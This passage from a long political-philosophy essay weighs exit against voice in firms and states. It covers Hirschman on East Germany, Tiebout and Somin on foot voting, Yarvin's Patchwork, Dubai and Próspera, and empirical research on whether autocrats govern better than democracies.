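The philosophers Daniel Jacob and Christian Neuhäuser take a position between Kling's and Anderson's. They agree that bosses can abuse their power, but argue that justice does not require every company to be democratic. A generous welfare state, perhaps with an unconditional basic income, would make it realistic to leave a bad job. The law would guarantee basic rights at work and could require works councils or board seats for employees. Jacob and Neuhäuser count these measures as regulation rather than democracy, because they call a company democratic only if all its workers have an equal vote. They also think the state should promote democratic companies so that people who want to work in one have a fair chance to do so.

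They do not expect this to remove every arbitrary order, but they argue that any that remained would be unobjectionable because such orders would not threaten anything important in workers' lives. A boss might still forbid chewing gum for no good reason, but could not ruin anyone who refused.

González-Ricoy replies that nobody can write laws or contracts that separate all acceptable orders from abusive ones. He imagines a personal assistant whose boss may ask her to hire a singer for a party but not a stripper, or to do unpleasant tasks but not tasks chosen because they are unpleasant. A law trying to list every such case would be expensive to enforce and would still miss some. A law that did cover every case would take away the flexibility that makes companies useful. Managers will therefore always have discretion, and González-Ricoy wants them to answer to the people they direct.

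He compares a well-regulated company with Bismarck's Germany, where a constitution protected people's rights but parliament had little power over the government. Most of us would not accept such a state just because its laws were good. But this argument again relies on the analogy between firms and states, and Jacob and Neuhäuser can answer that nobody under Bismarck could leave the country as easily as an employee with a basic income can leave a job.

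Discretion will remain, but this does not show that workers need equal votes to control it. A grievance procedure, a strong union or an independent arbitrator might prevent most petty abuse.

González-Ricoy's case is stronger for large decisions that break no law. Closing the bed factory violated nobody's contract, and threatening to resign is useless against managers who want everyone to leave. A basic income would have helped the engineer and the machinist afterwards but given them no influence over the closure. With a third of the board seats, their representatives could have heard of the plan and argued against it before the vote, though the shareholders' side could still have won.

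## Can citizens' freedom to leave take the place of their vote?

An engineer who resigns needs a new employer, while a citizen who emigrates needs another government to let her in and usually a new employer as well. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to leave any country, but no general right to enter another one.

### How many people leave their country?

The world had 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7 per cent of its population, according to UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025). Most were people living outside the country where they were born. The share has grown slowly since 1960, when it was 2.6 per cent, according to the Migration Policy Institute.

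This doesn't show that the other 96 per cent are trapped, since many people like where they live. Nor did all the migrants choose to go. The United Nations counts 36.9 million refugees. But governments make it harder for people to leave other countries by refusing to let them in. IOM's *World Migration Report 2026* (2026) finds that when governments restrict legal routes, people take irregular and more dangerous ones, so leaving can mean risking death on the way.

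Migrants may also lose the use of their professional qualifications, and many cannot vote in national elections where they settle. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) adds a less obvious loss, that of what he calls "understood complexity". When he first lived in Colombia, people would begin explaining a puzzling custom by saying that theirs was a very odd country, and they plainly enjoyed understanding it. A dialysis patient who knows which clerk can find her an earlier appointment could not use that knowledge abroad.

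### What happens to a state that people can easily leave?

Hirschman noticed that societies people could leave almost freely tended to have no state. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families routinely left a chief who was too demanding or bad at finding food and joined another band, so no chief could build lasting authority. Hirschman concluded that a state could not survive if its citizens could leave with almost no difficulty and did so whenever they were dissatisfied. But rulers threatened by easy exit have a reason to stop it, and Hirschman also recognised that plentiful empty land, which makes leaving attractive, has encouraged slavery where lords were strong enough to hold their workers.

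Money could be moved beyond rulers' reach before most people could leave. In the eighteenth century Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move their wealth abroad unseen. He thought it forced kings to govern more wisely, because they could no longer simply seize what they wanted. Adam Smith likewise expected owners of capital to move it out of a country that taxed them too heavily.

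By 1978 Hirschman was less pleased with this restraint. Rich people often moved their money abroad when a government planned to tax them more or help the poor, and the threat of this could amount to a veto on reform. No constitution grants them this veto, which they have in addition to their vote. Hirschman thought the threat was weaker in the largest countries, where the owners of capital have nowhere better to go and try to influence policy instead.

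Emigration can also help the people who stay. In the nineteenth century, many of Europe's potential revolutionaries emigrated to America, and Hirschman suggested that their departure made governments less afraid to give the vote to those who remained. He offered this as speculation and could find no research on it.

His clearest comparison is between Ireland and East Germany. In the late 1950s about 15 of every 1,000 people in Ireland emigrated each year, mostly to Britain. Politicians began to say the country was dying, and in 1958 the government adopted a plan to develop the economy. East Germany was also losing large numbers of people to a richer neighbour with the same language, and in 1961 its government built the Berlin Wall to stop them from leaving.

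Exit alone may not explain Ireland's response, because the Irish government also faced elections, and emigration had become an election issue for the first time. The two governments suffered similar losses, and the one that could lose office tried to make people want to stay. Even in Ireland, Hirschman could not tell how much of the later fall in emigration was due to the plan and how much to Britain's weaker economy.

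### How did leaving help to bring down East Germany?

Tietzel and Weber (1994), in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall*, argue that East Germany could not have suppressed opposition effectively without preventing people from leaving. But its government did let some people go. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, which draws on more than 20,000 pages of applications to leave, found that active opponents were more likely to get permission, though the authorities also punished them for applying. Pensioners were also more likely to get permission, while professionals were less likely to.

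In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, describes how mass flight and mass demonstrations combined to bring down the East German government, although he had usually expected departures to weaken protest. Some demonstrators chanted "We want out", while others chanted "We're staying here", which the government could hear as a threat.

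The departures encouraged protest for several plausible reasons. They showed people that the government was losing control and how many of their neighbours were unhappy. *We want out/We're staying put* (2021), a blog essay on Hirschman's account, also suggests that people take more risks at home when they know they could escape if things went wrong.

Evidence from East Germany also supports the older view of exit as a safety valve. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* examines an earlier reform that forced the government to issue more exit visas. The resulting emigration reduced participation in the 1989 protests, though this effect was partly offset because seeing others leave made more people want to go. Across East German towns and counties, protest rose with emigration at low levels of emigration and fell at high levels. Emigration can therefore help start a protest movement, but if too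 many people leave, few remain to join it.

The people who stayed used the crisis to demand a free election, which they got in March 1990. Exit helped them win a vote, but they did not treat it as a replacement for one.

### The case for voting with one's feet

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described how moving between towns could partly replace voting. Suppose one town charges each household $3,000 a year for basic services, and another charges $6,000 and runs excellent schools. Families with children can choose the second and retired couples the first. If everyone lived in one town, a majority would have to impose its choice on the rest. Residents would also leave a town that wasted their money.

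Tiebout assumed that people had many towns to choose from, knew what each offered and could move freely. He also assumed they lived on investment income, so they didn't need to live near a job. According to *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* (Hugh-Jones, 2010), later economists mostly concluded that exit alone would not make local governments efficient.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a different argument, about freedom and knowledge. *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (Somin, 2014) puts the chance of casting the deciding vote in an American presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. Nobody would call a person free to practise her religion if she had only that chance of choosing it. But someone who moves to another state almost always gets the government she chose.

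Someone deciding where to live also has more reason than a voter to choose carefully. Somin argues that it is rational for voters to learn little about politics, because one vote hardly ever matters. Shortly after the 2010 congressional elections, only 42 per cent of Americans knew that the Republicans had won the House but not the Senate. Between 1880 and 1920, by contrast, about a million Black Americans left the South for less oppressive states. Most had little schooling, and southern governments often tried to keep them ignorant, but they learned enough about conditions elsewhere to make a good decision.

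This is a strong argument for having different places to choose from, but it undervalues voting. A vote that changes the result changes it for everybody. If the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth $500 to the country. That may justify spending an evening reading about the candidates for a voter who cares about other people. Someone who moves can only choose among policies that others have already made.

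Somin wants to keep elections. He calls the ballot a major improvement on dictatorship and points out that no modern democracy has had a mass famine on its territory. He wants democracies to leave more decisions to states, towns and private communities, and to let more people immigrate.

Somin also thinks critics exaggerate the cost of moving. American households with incomes below $5,000 a year are twice as likely as the general population to move between states, partly because they have less property to leave behind. But people also move because they have lost a job or a home, so frequent moves are weak evidence that moving is cheap. Somin accepts that foot voting cannot protect land, since owners who leave cannot take it with them. He would have a central government limit what regional governments may do to it.

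### Patchwork, a world of states without votes

In *Patchwork*, Curtis Yarvin (writing as Moldbug, 2008) went much further than Tiebout or Somin. He wanted to replace existing countries with tens or even hundreds of thousands of independent mini-states, each owned by shareholders and run without regard to its residents' opinions. He thought residents who disliked their government should move, and wrote that "the design is all 'exit,' no 'voice.'"

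On this view, a state's residents are its customers. A ruler who treats them badly will lose taxpayers, and the value of the state's shares will fall. Yarvin thought elections gave power to whoever wanted it most, and that the winners then had to reward their supporters and deceive the public to keep it. A ruler who did not need popularity would have no reason to care what people thought, and so could let them think freely. Profit would also give the owners one measurable standard of good government, so they would not split into factions over what that meant.

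*Moldbug Sold Out* explains that, in addition to exit, Yarvin wanted a board of directors that represented the shareholders and could dismiss the ruler at any time. Government weapons would fire only with a cryptographic code, and the directors would hold a key that overrode the ruler's. If he refused to go, they could disable the weapons of anyone who fought for him. To stop him from arresting them first, the directors might live abroad, or the system might conceal who they were and how they voted.

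The Patchwork ruler therefore answers to owners but not to residents, much like the chief executive of the bed factory. The board's key to his weapons also partly supports Yarvin's critics, because the board would have little need of it if the threat of departures were enough to control a ruler.

In a 2009 exchange on Econlib, a critic worried that soldiers might side with a crowd, or that a general might seize the state's revenue. Yarvin replied that "technology obviates loyalty", which seems too confident. A software lock on a gun can stop a disloyal soldier from firing, but as long as people carry the guns, it cannot make them fire. The security forces in Leipzig did not shoot at the demonstrators in October 1989, and such locks would not have changed that. Whoever wrote the software or stole the directors' key would also have enormous power, and residents would have no lawful way to remove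 them.

Scott Alexander complains that Yarvin has abandoned these safeguards. Yarvin's early essays warned that a populist who won power through an election would be worse than ordinary democracy, and compared the likely result to Hitler. Yarvin has since urged President Trump to rule more like a dictator, although the United States has no shareholders' board above the president, no locked weapons and no patchwork of rival states. Alexander listed sixteen conditions from the old essays and judged that the Trump administration met none of them. He accepts that Yarvin may have changed his mind, but has not seen him explain why the old warnings no longer apply. His criticism is about Yarvin's consistency, and Patchwork could be a bad idea even if Yarvin had stuck to it.

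In September 2025 Yarvin debated the economist Glen Weyl in New York on the question "Should the U.S. Be Ruled by a CEO Dictator?" In its announcement, *Curtis Yarvin and E. Glen Weyl Debate*, the organiser, Open to Debate, summarised Yarvin's view that democracy has failed and is too slow, and that a chief executive with full power would cut through red tape. Weyl, who wanted to improve American democracy, asked "At what cost?", and the announcement cited the economic ruin that autocrats have caused.

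The question concerned one ruler for the whole United States, so the proposal no longer included the thousands of alternative states. Elsewhere Yarvin has argued that "a ship always has a captain". But passengers usually choose the voyage and get off at the next port, and a captain answers to the ship's owners and to courts on land.

### Who would keep the border open?

Buchanan wanted a central government to guarantee people's freedom to move between competing regions. Patchwork has no central government, so each ruler controls his own border and could block the departures that are supposed to restrain him. A defender can reply that closing the border would scare away new residents and reduce the value of the state.

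Whether a state run for profit would close its border depends on how much it would gain or lose by doing so. Suppose a mini-state has 100,000 residents and makes a profit of $5,000 a year from each. If that continues indefinitely and shareholders discount future income at 5 per cent a year, the state is worth $10 billion. With the border closed, it could take $15,000 a year from each resident, but nobody would move in, and some residents would die, escape or work less.

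| Border | Profit in the first year | Yearly decline in profit | Value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | $0.5 billion | None | $10 billion |
| Closed | $1.5 billion | 15 per cent | $7.5 billion |
| Closed | $1.5 billion | 8 per cent | About $11.5 billion |

The shareholders' interest protects residents' right to leave only while captive residents are worth less to shareholders than free ones. A board acting on that interest should dismiss a ruler who closes the border if profit would fall by 15 per cent a year, but approve of the closure if profit would fall by only 8 per cent a year.

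Rival states might also cooperate. An agreement to fix taxes would be hard to keep across thousands of states, since any one of them could gain residents by charging less. An agreement to send back people who flee could be easier to keep, because every ruler who signs it benefits. Hungary had such an agreement with East Germany for twenty years, until it stopped complying in September 1989. The Fugitive Slave Acts of 1793 and 1850 were a harsher version in the United States, and let slaveholders recover people who had escaped to free states. Somin mentions them as examples of federal power used on behalf of slavery.

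Cooperation between governments to limit exit can be benign. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, to make it less rewarding for companies to move their profits. Montesquieu might have called this a conspiracy of princes, but someone who shares Hirschman's worry about capital flight would see it as weakening a veto that companies hold over governments without being elected.

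The hardest question for Patchwork may be who would accept people it is unprofitable to govern. If the dialysis patient pays $6,000 a year in tax and her treatment costs $60,000, a state run for profit would have a financial reason to turn her away, however badly her present ruler treats her. Kevin Carson, an anarchist writer, objects that people without the capital to start their own state would be free only to choose which "techno-feudal lord" ruled them, and the patient might not have even that choice. Yarvin recognized the problem and, after joking about turning unproductive people into biodiesel, suggested sealing them in cells with a virtual world to live in.

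A better answer would be a fund that pays states to accept people who are old, poor or sick. But some authority above the states would have to make them contribute to it. West Germany had to let East Germans in because it regarded them as its own citizens, but few people who want to leave a dictatorship have a rich democracy that must admit them.

### Do competing states need elections less?

Hugh-Jones offers a more careful version of the idea that exit can replace voting. In his model, a ruler first decides how much to invest in making the country richer. An election may follow. Whoever is then in power sets taxes, and citizens can move their assets abroad. Good rulers take nothing for themselves, while bad rulers take as much as they can without driving the assets away. Citizens under a bad ruler therefore end up with exactly what they could have got elsewhere.

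Elections help citizens replace bad rulers, but they also discourage those rulers from investing, because somebody else may collect the reward. Suppose an investment of L produces 2√L. A bad ruler who is certain to stay invests 1 and produces 2. If there is a 40 per cent chance that an election will remove him, he invests only 0.36 and produces 1.2. If half of all possible replacements are good, citizens have a 20 per cent chance of keeping the whole 1.2, and otherwise get only what they could have had abroad.

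| What citizens could get abroad | Citizens without an election | Citizens with a 40 per cent chance of one | Bad ruler without an election | Bad ruler with a 40 per cent chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

When citizens could get only 0.1 abroad, they gain 0.22 from the chance of an election and the bad ruler loses 0.60. When they could get 0.5, they gain 0.14 and he loses 0.44. Better options abroad give both sides less reason to fight over democracy, so Hugh-Jones predicts fewer changes towards or away from it.

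When he calls competition between states a substitute for democracy, he means that more of one reduces the demand for the other, as cheap tea may reduce the demand for coffee. Citizens who can leave can still have a use for a vote. In the example, they gain from the election even when their alternative abroad is good.

Very strong competition can make things worse. If citizens could get 0.7 abroad and the chance of an election stayed at 40 per cent, a bad ruler could not recover the cost of investing and would invest nothing. Hugh-Jones suggests that something like this may have happened in Zimbabwe, where the government plundered farms while an estimated 3.4 million people left, many of them for South Africa. The model also assumes that rulers cannot make it harder to leave, so it does not test the main objection to Patchwork, which is that they could.

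To test his prediction, Hugh-Jones used data on countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. He measured how freely money could move in and out of each country's neighbours, assuming that people often protect their assets by sending them somewhere close. Political change was rarer where the neighbours were financially open. If their neighbours had been noticeably more open (by one standard deviation), democracies would have been about a third as likely to change regime, and dictatorships about three quarters as likely. The result for dictatorships was weak, and was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for lasting differences between countries.

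That weakness matters because a rival theory also predicts that open finance protects democracies. If rich people can move their money abroad, they have less to fear from voters who want to tax it, and so less reason to support a coup. The rival theory predicts that open finance makes dictatorships more likely to democratise, while Hugh-Jones predicts that it makes them less likely to. His data favour his prediction, but not strongly enough to settle the question. The data measure only the movement of money, which can be free to leave a country when most of its people are not. A dictatorship can also be stable without treating anyone well.

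### Can people in Dubai vote with their feet?

Roughly nine in ten residents of Dubai are foreigners, and nobody there elects the ruler. In a later essay, *The global competition between exit- and voice-based legitimacy*, Hugh-Jones argues that the ruler's authority rests on people's choice to come, whether they are London accountants or Pakistani building workers. He calls this "exit-based legitimacy". Critics reply that recruiters deceive the poorer workers. Hugh-Jones doubts that so many people could be fooled for decades, and asks whether their alternatives in Pakistan are any better. He admits that moving country has huge costs, especially for the poor.

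Workers may know what awaits them and still find it hard to leave once they arrive. A migrant's right to live in the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, usually depends on a job. The law now lets most workers change employers after giving notice, and forbids employers to keep their passports. But human rights organisations have documented employers who keep them anyway, and workers who owe recruiters so much that they cannot afford to go home. An employer can also report a missing worker as having absconded, and the worker may then lose the right to stay and work. Domestic workers, who often live in their employer's house, are particularly vulnerable.

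An accountant with savings and a British passport can leave Dubai in a week. A builder in debt has the same legal right to leave, but is much less able to use it to get better treatment. He cannot make up for this with voice, because the United Arab Emirates bans trade unions and can deport workers who strike.

Dubai also relies on other states to take its residents back, which would not work if every state were like Dubai. Most of its residents are citizens of other countries and can return there if they lose their jobs, fall ill or grow old. Countries that give their citizens a vote, or at least a permanent right of residence, look after many of the people Dubai no longer employs.

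### What happened to Próspera?

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt to build a privately governed town on a similar principle. A 2013 law allowed special zones with their own regulations, taxes and courts, and an American-backed company opened Próspera under it. Residents join by signing an agreement, and can leave. The company still planned to let residents and landowners elect five of the nine council members, and to appoint the other four itself. Since decisions need a two-thirds majority, those four seats would give the company a veto.

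People who had signed no agreement with the zone objected to it. In the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock, many feared that the government would take their land for the zone, although the company promised not to ask the government to do so. Xiomara Castro won the 2021 presidential election after promising to abolish the zones. Congress unanimously repealed the law in 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

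The company says that the original law and an investment treaty guarantee its status for fifty years. It has claimed almost $11 billion from Honduras before an arbitration tribunal linked to the World Bank, a huge sum for one of the poorest countries in the Americas. At the start of 2026, Próspera was still operating and the claim was undecided, but the town had no valid Honduran law behind it. In January a more business-friendly president, Nasry Asfura, took office after another election. Próspera's future again depended partly on how Hondurans had voted, even though the town was designed to need little politics.

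## Have benevolent dictators governed better than democracies?

People who favour rule by one capable leader usually point to Singapore, where Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister from 1959 to 1990. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) puts average growth in income per head at 6.26 per cent a year over his last thirty years in office, enough to increase it more than sixfold. His government housed most of the population in public flats, punished corruption and courted foreign companies. It also imprisoned opponents without trial and restricted the press.

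China is the other common example. Its income per head grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent a year after his death in 1976, according to *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005). Deng Xiaoping came to power in 1978 and let farmers and private businesses keep more of what they earned.

Most research on benevolent dictators measures economic growth, which is only part of good government, because a leader can make a country richer and still jail people for what they write.

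### Why might an unelected ruler govern well?

In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel Bell defends a system in which a ruling party selects the national leaders. A future leader might pass an examination, then run a county and later a province, with each promotion depending on success in the previous job. Bell would keep elections for local government. He thinks most voters know too little to choose national leaders, and that elected politicians neglect people who cannot vote, such as future generations. He concedes that a selected elite may become corrupt or closed to outsiders.

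It is doubtful that China promotes people this way. In 2012 the political scientists Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence that officials who delivered faster growth rose higher in the Communist Party. They found that ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue helped. In any case, Bell defends rule by selected officials, which is different from rule by one person they cannot remove.

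In a 1993 article, the economist Mancur Olson explained why even a selfish ruler might govern tolerably. He discussed Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but drove off roving bandits. Many of his subjects wanted to keep him. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, but Feng was what Olson called a stationary bandit, who taxes the same people every year and so gains by leaving them something to plant.

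Suppose a village would harvest 100 tonnes of grain if nobody taxed it, and each percentage point of tax makes the villagers grow one tonne less. A tax of 40 per cent brings the ruler 24 tonnes, 50 per cent brings 25, and 60 per cent brings 24 again, so he chooses 50. He could instead seize the whole harvest, the seed and the oxen, together worth 100 tonnes, but the village would then grow nothing the next year, so whether he taxes or seizes depends on how long he expects to stay.

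| Yearly risk of losing power | Expected total from taxing | Total from seizing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 250 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 25 per cent | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 40 per cent | 62.5 tonnes | 100 tonnes |

When the yearly risk of losing power is above 25 per cent, the same ruler gains more by robbing his subjects. A plot in the army or a rebellion in the next province could be enough to make him switch.

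A secure ruler also has some reason to invest. If he must spend 10 tonnes on an irrigation channel that raises the harvest by 30, he collects 15 more in tax, so he digs it. If it would raise the harvest by only 16, he would collect 8 more and would not dig it, even though the village as a whole would gain.

Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, reads Olson as ranking secure dictators above democratic leaders. But Olson also explains in his article why a ruling majority may take less than a secure dictator, since its members earn their living in the economy they tax. Suppose a majority grows 60 of the village's 100 tonnes and votes for a 10 per cent tax on everyone, payable to itself. If the harvest then shrinks to 90 tonnes, the majority ends up with 57.6, less than the 60 it had without the tax.

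Long rule does not guarantee the restraint that Olson expected of secure rulers. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1965 to 1997. By Easterly and Pennings' figures, income per head fell by 3.2 per cent a year, to little more than a third of its starting level. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) recounts that he amassed about $5 billion, partly by diverting foreign aid and loans, and that his relatives took $71 million from the national bank in 1977 alone. Perhaps Mobutu never felt secure. Outsiders can't tell from the length of a ruler's tenure how long he expected to stay in power.

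### Why are the best and worst records both autocratic?

Growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, so lists of autocratic success stories are misleading. Millemaci (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, calls this variation the "autocratic gamble" and describes it as one of the best-established facts in the field.

In a hypothetical world of 100 democracies and 100 autocracies, every democracy grows by 2 per cent a year. Ten autocracies grow by 6 per cent, ten shrink by 2 per cent, and the other eighty grow by 2 per cent, so average growth is 2 per cent in both groups. A country that became an autocracy would have a one in ten chance of growing by 6 per cent and the same chance of shrinking by 2 per cent. Someone who studied only the ten fastest-growing countries would find only autocracies, and might wrongly conclude that autocracy causes growth.

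NYU DRI's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* says that "for every Lee Kuan Yew, there is a Jean-Bédel Bokassa". Bokassa crowned himself emperor of Central Africa in 1977, which cost one of the world's poorest countries an estimated $30 million.

The risk of getting a bad ruler matters even if dictatorships and democracies perform equally well on average. An investor can spread her money over twenty countries and earn something close to the average. Most citizens have only one country and can't easily move to another if its ruler turns out like Mobutu.

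### How much difference does one leader make?

Leaders affect growth, but growth also affects who leads, because voters and plotters are more likely to remove a leader during a slump. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the economy did not determine when these leaders left. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after it.

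Growth changed more around these deaths than it normally would. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation above the average (better than about five in six others) raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. For autocrats, the estimate is 2.1 points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. In Mozambique, income per head shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who established a one-party communist state, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash.

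This is good evidence that autocrats affect growth, but it isn't evidence in favour of having one. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero.

Identifying which leaders were good is much harder. Growth under a leader reflects luck, regional booms and lasting features of the country as well as the leader's ability. Easterly and Pennings removed the effect of regional growth, compared each leader with others in the same country, and discounted the remaining difference more heavily where the country's growth was more erratic. They examined 646 leaders since 1950 who had served at least three years. For 93.5 per cent of them, they could not rule out that the leader had made no difference. On average, they could credit a leader with only 0.17 of a percentage point for each extra point of growth during the leader's term.

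Lee passes this test, with credit for about 2.1 of his 6.26 points a year. Deng fails it because China's growth was erratic and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. This seems unfair to Deng, whose successors inherited his reforms. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their method gives too little credit to leaders who permanently change a country. The method also oddly puts Dwight Eisenhower among the 18 leaders who were significantly bad for growth, partly because Europe was growing faster at the time.

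Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until his death in 1980, ranks first. He repeatedly won multi-party elections, though people sometimes list him among the benevolent autocrats. Leaders of established democracies made up 27 per cent of the sample and 11 of the 26 leaders with a significant positive effect.

Rizio and Skali asked how often autocrats do good, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. By chance alone, about 2.5 per cent of rulers would look significantly good for growth and another 2.5 per cent significantly bad. In their main estimate, 3.3 per cent of autocrats looked good, which is too close to 2.5 to mean much, while 6.8 per cent looked bad. Growth fell when the bad autocrats took power but did not speed up when the apparently good ones did, so many of the good ones may have inherited a boom.

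In their main estimate, they attribute all growth during a ruler's time in office to him and compare it with the world average. An autocrat who took over a country with long-standing problems could therefore look worse than he was. The comparison of growth before and after rulers took power is better evidence, because it compares each country with its own past.

Growth may also vary more in autocracies than in democracies for reasons largely unrelated to rulers' characters. Easterly found that growth varied far more within a single autocrat's time in office than between autocrats. Democracies may cope better with shocks such as a fall in the price of copper. But autocracies are also more often poor, at war or dependent on commodity exports, and when Easterly accounted for such differences, he no longer found a reliable link between autocracy and unstable growth.

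### Do countries grow faster after becoming democracies?

Democracies are much richer on average than other countries, but that could be because wealth makes it easier for a country to become or remain democratic. Comparing a country before and after it holds free elections is not enough either, because dictatorships often fall during economic crises, and the economy might have recovered under any government.

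Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, allowed for this by controlling for each country's income over the previous four years. Using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, they estimated that becoming a democracy eventually raises income per head by about 20 per cent. If the gain took 25 years to arrive, it would add about 0.7 of a percentage point to growth each year, which is valuable but much smaller than the gap between Lee's record and Mobutu's.

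In a comment on this work, Eberhardt showed that leaving out a few observations could change the result considerably. When he allowed democracy's effect to vary between countries, he still found a long-run benefit, but only about half as large. In *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, he suggests that the benefit may depend on how rich and educated a country already is, and on whether it became democratic peacefully.

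Autocracies seem to do better in newer data. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) reports that more democratic countries grew more slowly between 2001 and 2019, even after allowing for how rich they were at the start. Those years include much of China's boom.

They also rely on governments' own growth figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked such figures against satellite measurements of night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Places usually get brighter as they get richer, and a government cannot easily fake the light. For the same increase in brightness, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies exaggerate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so they would report actual growth of 2 per cent as 2.7 per cent.

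Martinez explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that the exaggeration appears mainly in public investment and government consumption. Trade figures are more reliable because the trading partner keeps records too. If the average exaggeration applied to a country that reported 6 per cent growth, its true growth would be about 4.4 per cent, which is still fast. But an average can't correct the figures of any one country, and most of Lee's boom came before these satellite data begin.

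Some autocrats have made it dangerous to report honest statistics. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's work, the Soviet Union executed officials in charge of its 1937 census because the results displeased the government.

### Have democracies prevented famine?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Famines are usually cheap to prevent, for example by paying hungry people to build roads so that they can buy food. Rulers do not starve, so they may not bother to prevent famines. Elections give them a reason to act, and a free press reports where people are going hungry.

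He mainly contrasted India with China. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, and India has had nothing comparable since independence in 1947. In China, the famine that followed Mao's forced collectivisation of farming killed perhaps 30 million people between 1958 and 1961. Local officials had reported enormous harvests to please their superiors. According to Sen, at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

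Critics such as the political scientist Olivier Rubin point to food crises under elected governments, including those in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders of the claim that functioning democracies prevent famine can reply that these democracies were young and weak, and that far fewer people died than in China. But the claim becomes circular if "functioning" describes any democracy that has avoided famine. Democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful, which protects people from hunger whether or not they vote.

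Sen did not think elections had solved hunger in general. He and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's death rate in ordinary years was so much higher than China's that it caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had in total. Unlike a famine, a child's death from diarrhoea in a village without clean water doesn't usually make headlines or bring down a government.

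The comparison between Mao's China and democratic India is perhaps the best evidence that democracy prevents the worst outcomes, even where it does not produce the best ones. China had lower mortality than India in ordinary years, but it also had the famine of 1959–61, and democratic India had no famine on that scale.

### What sets successful autocracies apart?

The economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu looked for an answer in the incentives of the insiders who keep an autocrat in power, such as party leaders or generals. Insiders who could replace a bad ruler may still keep him if they expect to lose power with him. Suppose each insider gets 6 a year under a bad ruler and would get 10 under a better one, but loses everything if another group takes over. If the insiders have an 80 per cent chance of keeping power after removing him, they can expect 8 on average and should remove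 him. If the chance is 40 per cent, they can expect only 4 and will keep him.

A ruler who wants to be safe therefore has a reason to make his insiders insecure. He can fill posts with relatives or split the army into rival units so that nobody expects to survive his fall. Besley and Kudamatsu found that successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. Easterly summarises their argument as saying that autocracy works best when the individual leader matters least.

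Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu tested a similar idea on 176 countries in *The Personalist Penalty* (2025, revised January 2026). They separated personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, where a party, a legislature or the army as an organisation limits the ruler.

| Type of government, 1961–2010 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Democracy | 2.40 per cent |
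| Institutionalised autocracy | 2.31 per cent |
| Personalist autocracy | 1.37 per cent |

Over fifty years, one extra percentage point of growth makes a country about 64 per cent richer. But these are simple averages. When Blattman and colleagues applied the method of Acemoglu and colleagues, the result depended on how they measured personal rule. In three of seven combinations of measures, personalist autocracies did significantly worse than both other types, with income about 1 per cent lower than in democracies in the first year after a change of regime. They found no significant difference in the other four.

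The measures often disagree about who counts as a personalist ruler. They mostly agree about Augusto Pinochet in Chile but not about Mao. On every measure, though, whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, the personalist ones were responsible. Institutionalised autocracies never differed significantly from democracies, although this does not prove that they did equally well. If institutionalised autocracies exaggerated their growth by as much as the average Martinez found, their true growth rate would be about 1.7 per cent, not the reported 2.31.

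Two older findings are consistent with this. Jones and Olken detected no effect when autocrats died in countries with political parties, but a strong one in countries without them. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) found, using data going back to 1789, that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies.

Blattman and colleagues found signs of several causes, which varied with the measure they used. By some measures, private investment was lower under personal rule. By another, fewer children went to school, more died young, and civil war was more common. An investor has little protection when one man can take her factory, just as Londoners had little protection when they lent to James I. Subordinates may also hide bad news from a ruler whom nobody can restrain, as China's local officials did during the famine.

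Lee and Deng both depended on insiders more than their reputations suggest. Lee had to keep his party's support and win elections, though on terms that heavily favoured him. In 1961 so many of his party's legislators broke away that his government barely kept its majority. Deng never held the top post in either the party or the state. He shared power with other veteran leaders, some of whom resisted his reforms. In 1980 he warned against concentrating too much authority in one person.

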